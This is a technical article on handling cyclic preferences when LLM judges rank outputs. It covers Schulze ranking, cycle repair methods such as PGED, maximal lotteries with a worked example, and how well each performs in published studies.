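The Schulze method compares chains of majorities. A chain is only as strong as its weakest majority, and one candidate ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. C beats A directly at 0.95, while A can reach C only through wins of 0.55, so C ranks above A. Every other pair has equally strong chains in both directions, which leaves B, C and D tied for first.

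### Does repair choose better outputs?

Gupta and Kumar tested cycle repair by ranking the eight summarization systems on coherence and using Kendall's τ to compare the results with the human ranking.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.571 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 0.714 |
| Schulze | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 0.643 |
| Minimum feedback arc set | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 0.643 |

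Repair helped one judge, hurt another and made no difference to the other two. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 0.071. Each of the two differences in the table is therefore equivalent to reversing one pair. Gupta and Kumar explain that cycles were too rare to affect the overall ranking much. We learn little from this test about individual documents, where the cycles were. For best-of-n selection, it would be more informative to repair each document's verdicts and check whether the top summary improved.

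*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PGED, which combines several judges' preferences and removes the cycles. It adds up the judges' preferences on each pair of outputs, then removes preferences with as little total weight as it can until no cycle remains. It ranks each output by how many others it can reach by following the remaining preferences from winner to loser.

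An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), gives detailed results. Qwen2 72B wrote ten answers to each question, and the judges picked one. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks covering coding, maths and general instructions.

| Judge | Cycles kept | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
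| Qwen2 7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| The three small judges together | 54.9 | 56.1 |

Combining the small judges added at least 2.1 points over using any one of them alone, a larger gain than the combination then got from removing cycles. For Qwen2 72B, about four fifths of the gain from removing cycles came from the coding benchmark HumanEval, and the other four benchmarks each gained less than a point.

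The comparison may also overstate the benefit of repair. In a top cycle, every member can reach every other, so they all tie when ranked by how many outputs each can reach. If the version that kept cycles used this ranking, it chose among them arbitrarily. A fairer baseline is picking the answer with the most votes from the three judges, which scored 53.7. PGED beat this by 2.3 points, so repair seems to have some value here, although the paper gives no error bars.

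Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, deal with the computational problem. They show that the most likely ranking is easy to find if each candidate can have two numbers, x and y, such that

ln(p_ij/p_ji) = x_i y_j − y_i x_j

Here p_ij is the probability that i beats j. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every y is 1, but the formula also allows cycles. The algorithm treats each candidate's numbers as an arrow in the plane:

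1. Add a closing arrow, so that all the arrows together sum to zero.
2. Sort the arrows by angle, anticlockwise.
3. Starting after the closing arrow, read off the candidates in order.

The arrows form a closed polygon when laid end to end, and a ranking's likelihood rises with the polygon's signed area. Sorting the arrows by angle makes the polygon convex, which gives the largest possible area. Real verdicts seldom fit the formula exactly (the four-candidate example doesn't), so the method starts from the closest fit.

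Liu and colleagues tested the method on 3,600 small tournaments, each with one judge, seven models of similar strength and five questions from Arena-Hard. About 35% contained a cycle. In those, the method's average shortfall from the most likely ranking was 0.055 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.071 for Copeland and 0.099 for a version of Borda that adds up log-odds. Over all the tournaments, Copeland did very slightly better.

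This tests how well each ranking fits the judge's verdicts, not whether it agrees with people. For seven models, a program can also find the most likely ranking exactly by checking all 5,040 orders. Even with 18 candidates, an exact search took less than half a second, far less time than a judge would need to compare all 153 pairs.

All the cycles in this test came from counting wins over five questions, as in Condorcet's paradox. The judges scored each answer separately, so no single question could produce a cycle. Adding up the scores instead of the wins would have avoided the cycles, but then questions with large score differences would count for more.

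### Choosing by lottery

If the cycle reflects a real conflict, any single ranking hides it. A developer could report the whole top cycle as tied, but in the example that means all four candidates. A maximal lottery gives more guidance. It assigns each candidate a probability so that a candidate drawn with those probabilities does at least as well, on average, as any fixed opponent. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later proposed them independently.

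Finding one is the same as solving a two-player game in which each player picks a candidate and the payoff is the margin between them. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of picking A, B, C and D in the example. The average margin must be at least zero against each possible opponent:

- Against A: 0.9c − 0.1b − 0.1d ≥ 0
- Against B: 0.1a − 0.1c − 0.1d ≥ 0
- Against C: 0.1b + 0.1d − 0.9a ≥ 0
- Against D: 0.1a + 0.1b − 0.1c ≥ 0

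The conditions for A, B and C combine into

9c ≥ b + d ≥ 9a ≥ 9c + 9d

This is possible only if d = 0, which makes a and c equal and b nine times as large as each. The probabilities add up to 1, so B gets 9/11 and A and C get 1/11 each. These values also satisfy the condition for D.

B does well because only A beats it, and a small chance of picking C is enough to offset A's advantage over B. C's large win over A therefore helps B more than it helps C, even though C is the Borda winner.

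Some researchers use only the direction of each majority and treat every margin as 1. The same conditions then become

c ≥ b + d ≥ a ≥ c + d

Again d must be 0, but now a, b and c are equal, so A, B and C get one third each. As with the scoring rules, the result depends on whether margins count.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Copies of an output don't distort the result either. Four copies of D changed the Borda winner earlier, but they would leave this lottery unchanged, and copies of A would only split A's probability between them and A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) counts this among the advantages of maximal lotteries for ranking AI agents, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that they suit training language models.

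However, lotteries can be very sensitive to whose verdicts they combine. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer 3 to 1, which makes a cycle. The lottery always picks model 1 if slightly more than half the users speak English, but picks models 1 and 3 almost half the time each if slightly fewer than half do.

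Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust version of the lottery that maximises its result in the group where it does worst. On LMArena's pooled votes, the ordinary lottery always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they divide the votes by language, the robust lottery spreads its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that training language models towards this kind of equilibrium may be too pessimistic when there is no opponent, because the equilibrium guards against the worst possible one. The objection also applies to best-of-n selection, since a user who asks for one good answer isn't playing against anyone.

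### Models that can represent cycles

A reward model that gives each output one number can't represent a cycle. The General Preference Model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each output several numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow. The formula in *Close and Sort* shows why this helps. If three outputs have arrows of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle, each output beats the next. In the 2024 paper's tests, the model predicted cyclic preferences better than a Bradley–Terry model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) goes further by separating the transitive part of the preferences from the cyclic part.

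The extra flexibility of methods that can represent cycles is useful only if the cycles are real. Tang and colleagues found that such methods predicted Chatbot Arena's human votes no better than Elo did.

A language model that samples its answers is already a lottery over outputs, so a developer can train it towards a maximal lottery. The goal is a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model. Direct Nash Optimization is one method designed for this.

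Tsai, Nanda and colleagues re-implemented its practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). After three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%.

These gains don't show that representing cycles helps. In the practical version, GPT-4o rates each response separately, and training uses pairs whose ratings are far apart. Pairs built from a single set of ratings can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues note that the practical version loses the theory's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Each result also comes from only one training run. GPT-4o supplied example answers for training, served as the opponent and judged the test results, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward answers that resemble its own.

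### Matching the response to the cycle

When random error causes a cycle, the remedy is to collect more verdicts. If the cycle disappears when the judge sees the same outputs again in both orders and with different wording, averaging the verdicts has solved the problem. If the budget runs out first, Kemeny's method is a sensible way to use the verdicts already collected, because its assumption of independent errors is roughly right. A lottery is less suitable here because it would add more randomness.

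When there is a right answer, as with a maths problem or a program that must pass tests, a cycle containing both correct and incorrect outputs includes at least one mistaken verdict. Repair can't identify the mistake if the judge makes it consistently. If A were the only correct solution in the example, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze would all reject it, and the lottery based on margins would pick it one time in 11. It makes more sense to check the outputs in the top cycle another way, by running the program or asking the judge about specific steps. Guan and Du's results on chess problems support this, because specific criteria raised accuracy more than a change of format did.

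A cycle may not be a mistake if it comes from a conflict between legitimate criteria, such as accuracy and brevity. Separate scores would remove the cycle, but only by giving each criterion a fixed weight. A developer who knows what users need should set those weights openly. If the developer doesn't know, a leaderboard can report the models as tied, and a system that makes the same kind of choice many times can use a lottery so that it doesn't always favor the same criterion.

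Close margins make these cases hard to tell apart without many more verdicts. For a single answer to a single user, collecting them is rarely worthwhile, and any member of the top cycle that passes the available checks is a reasonable choice.
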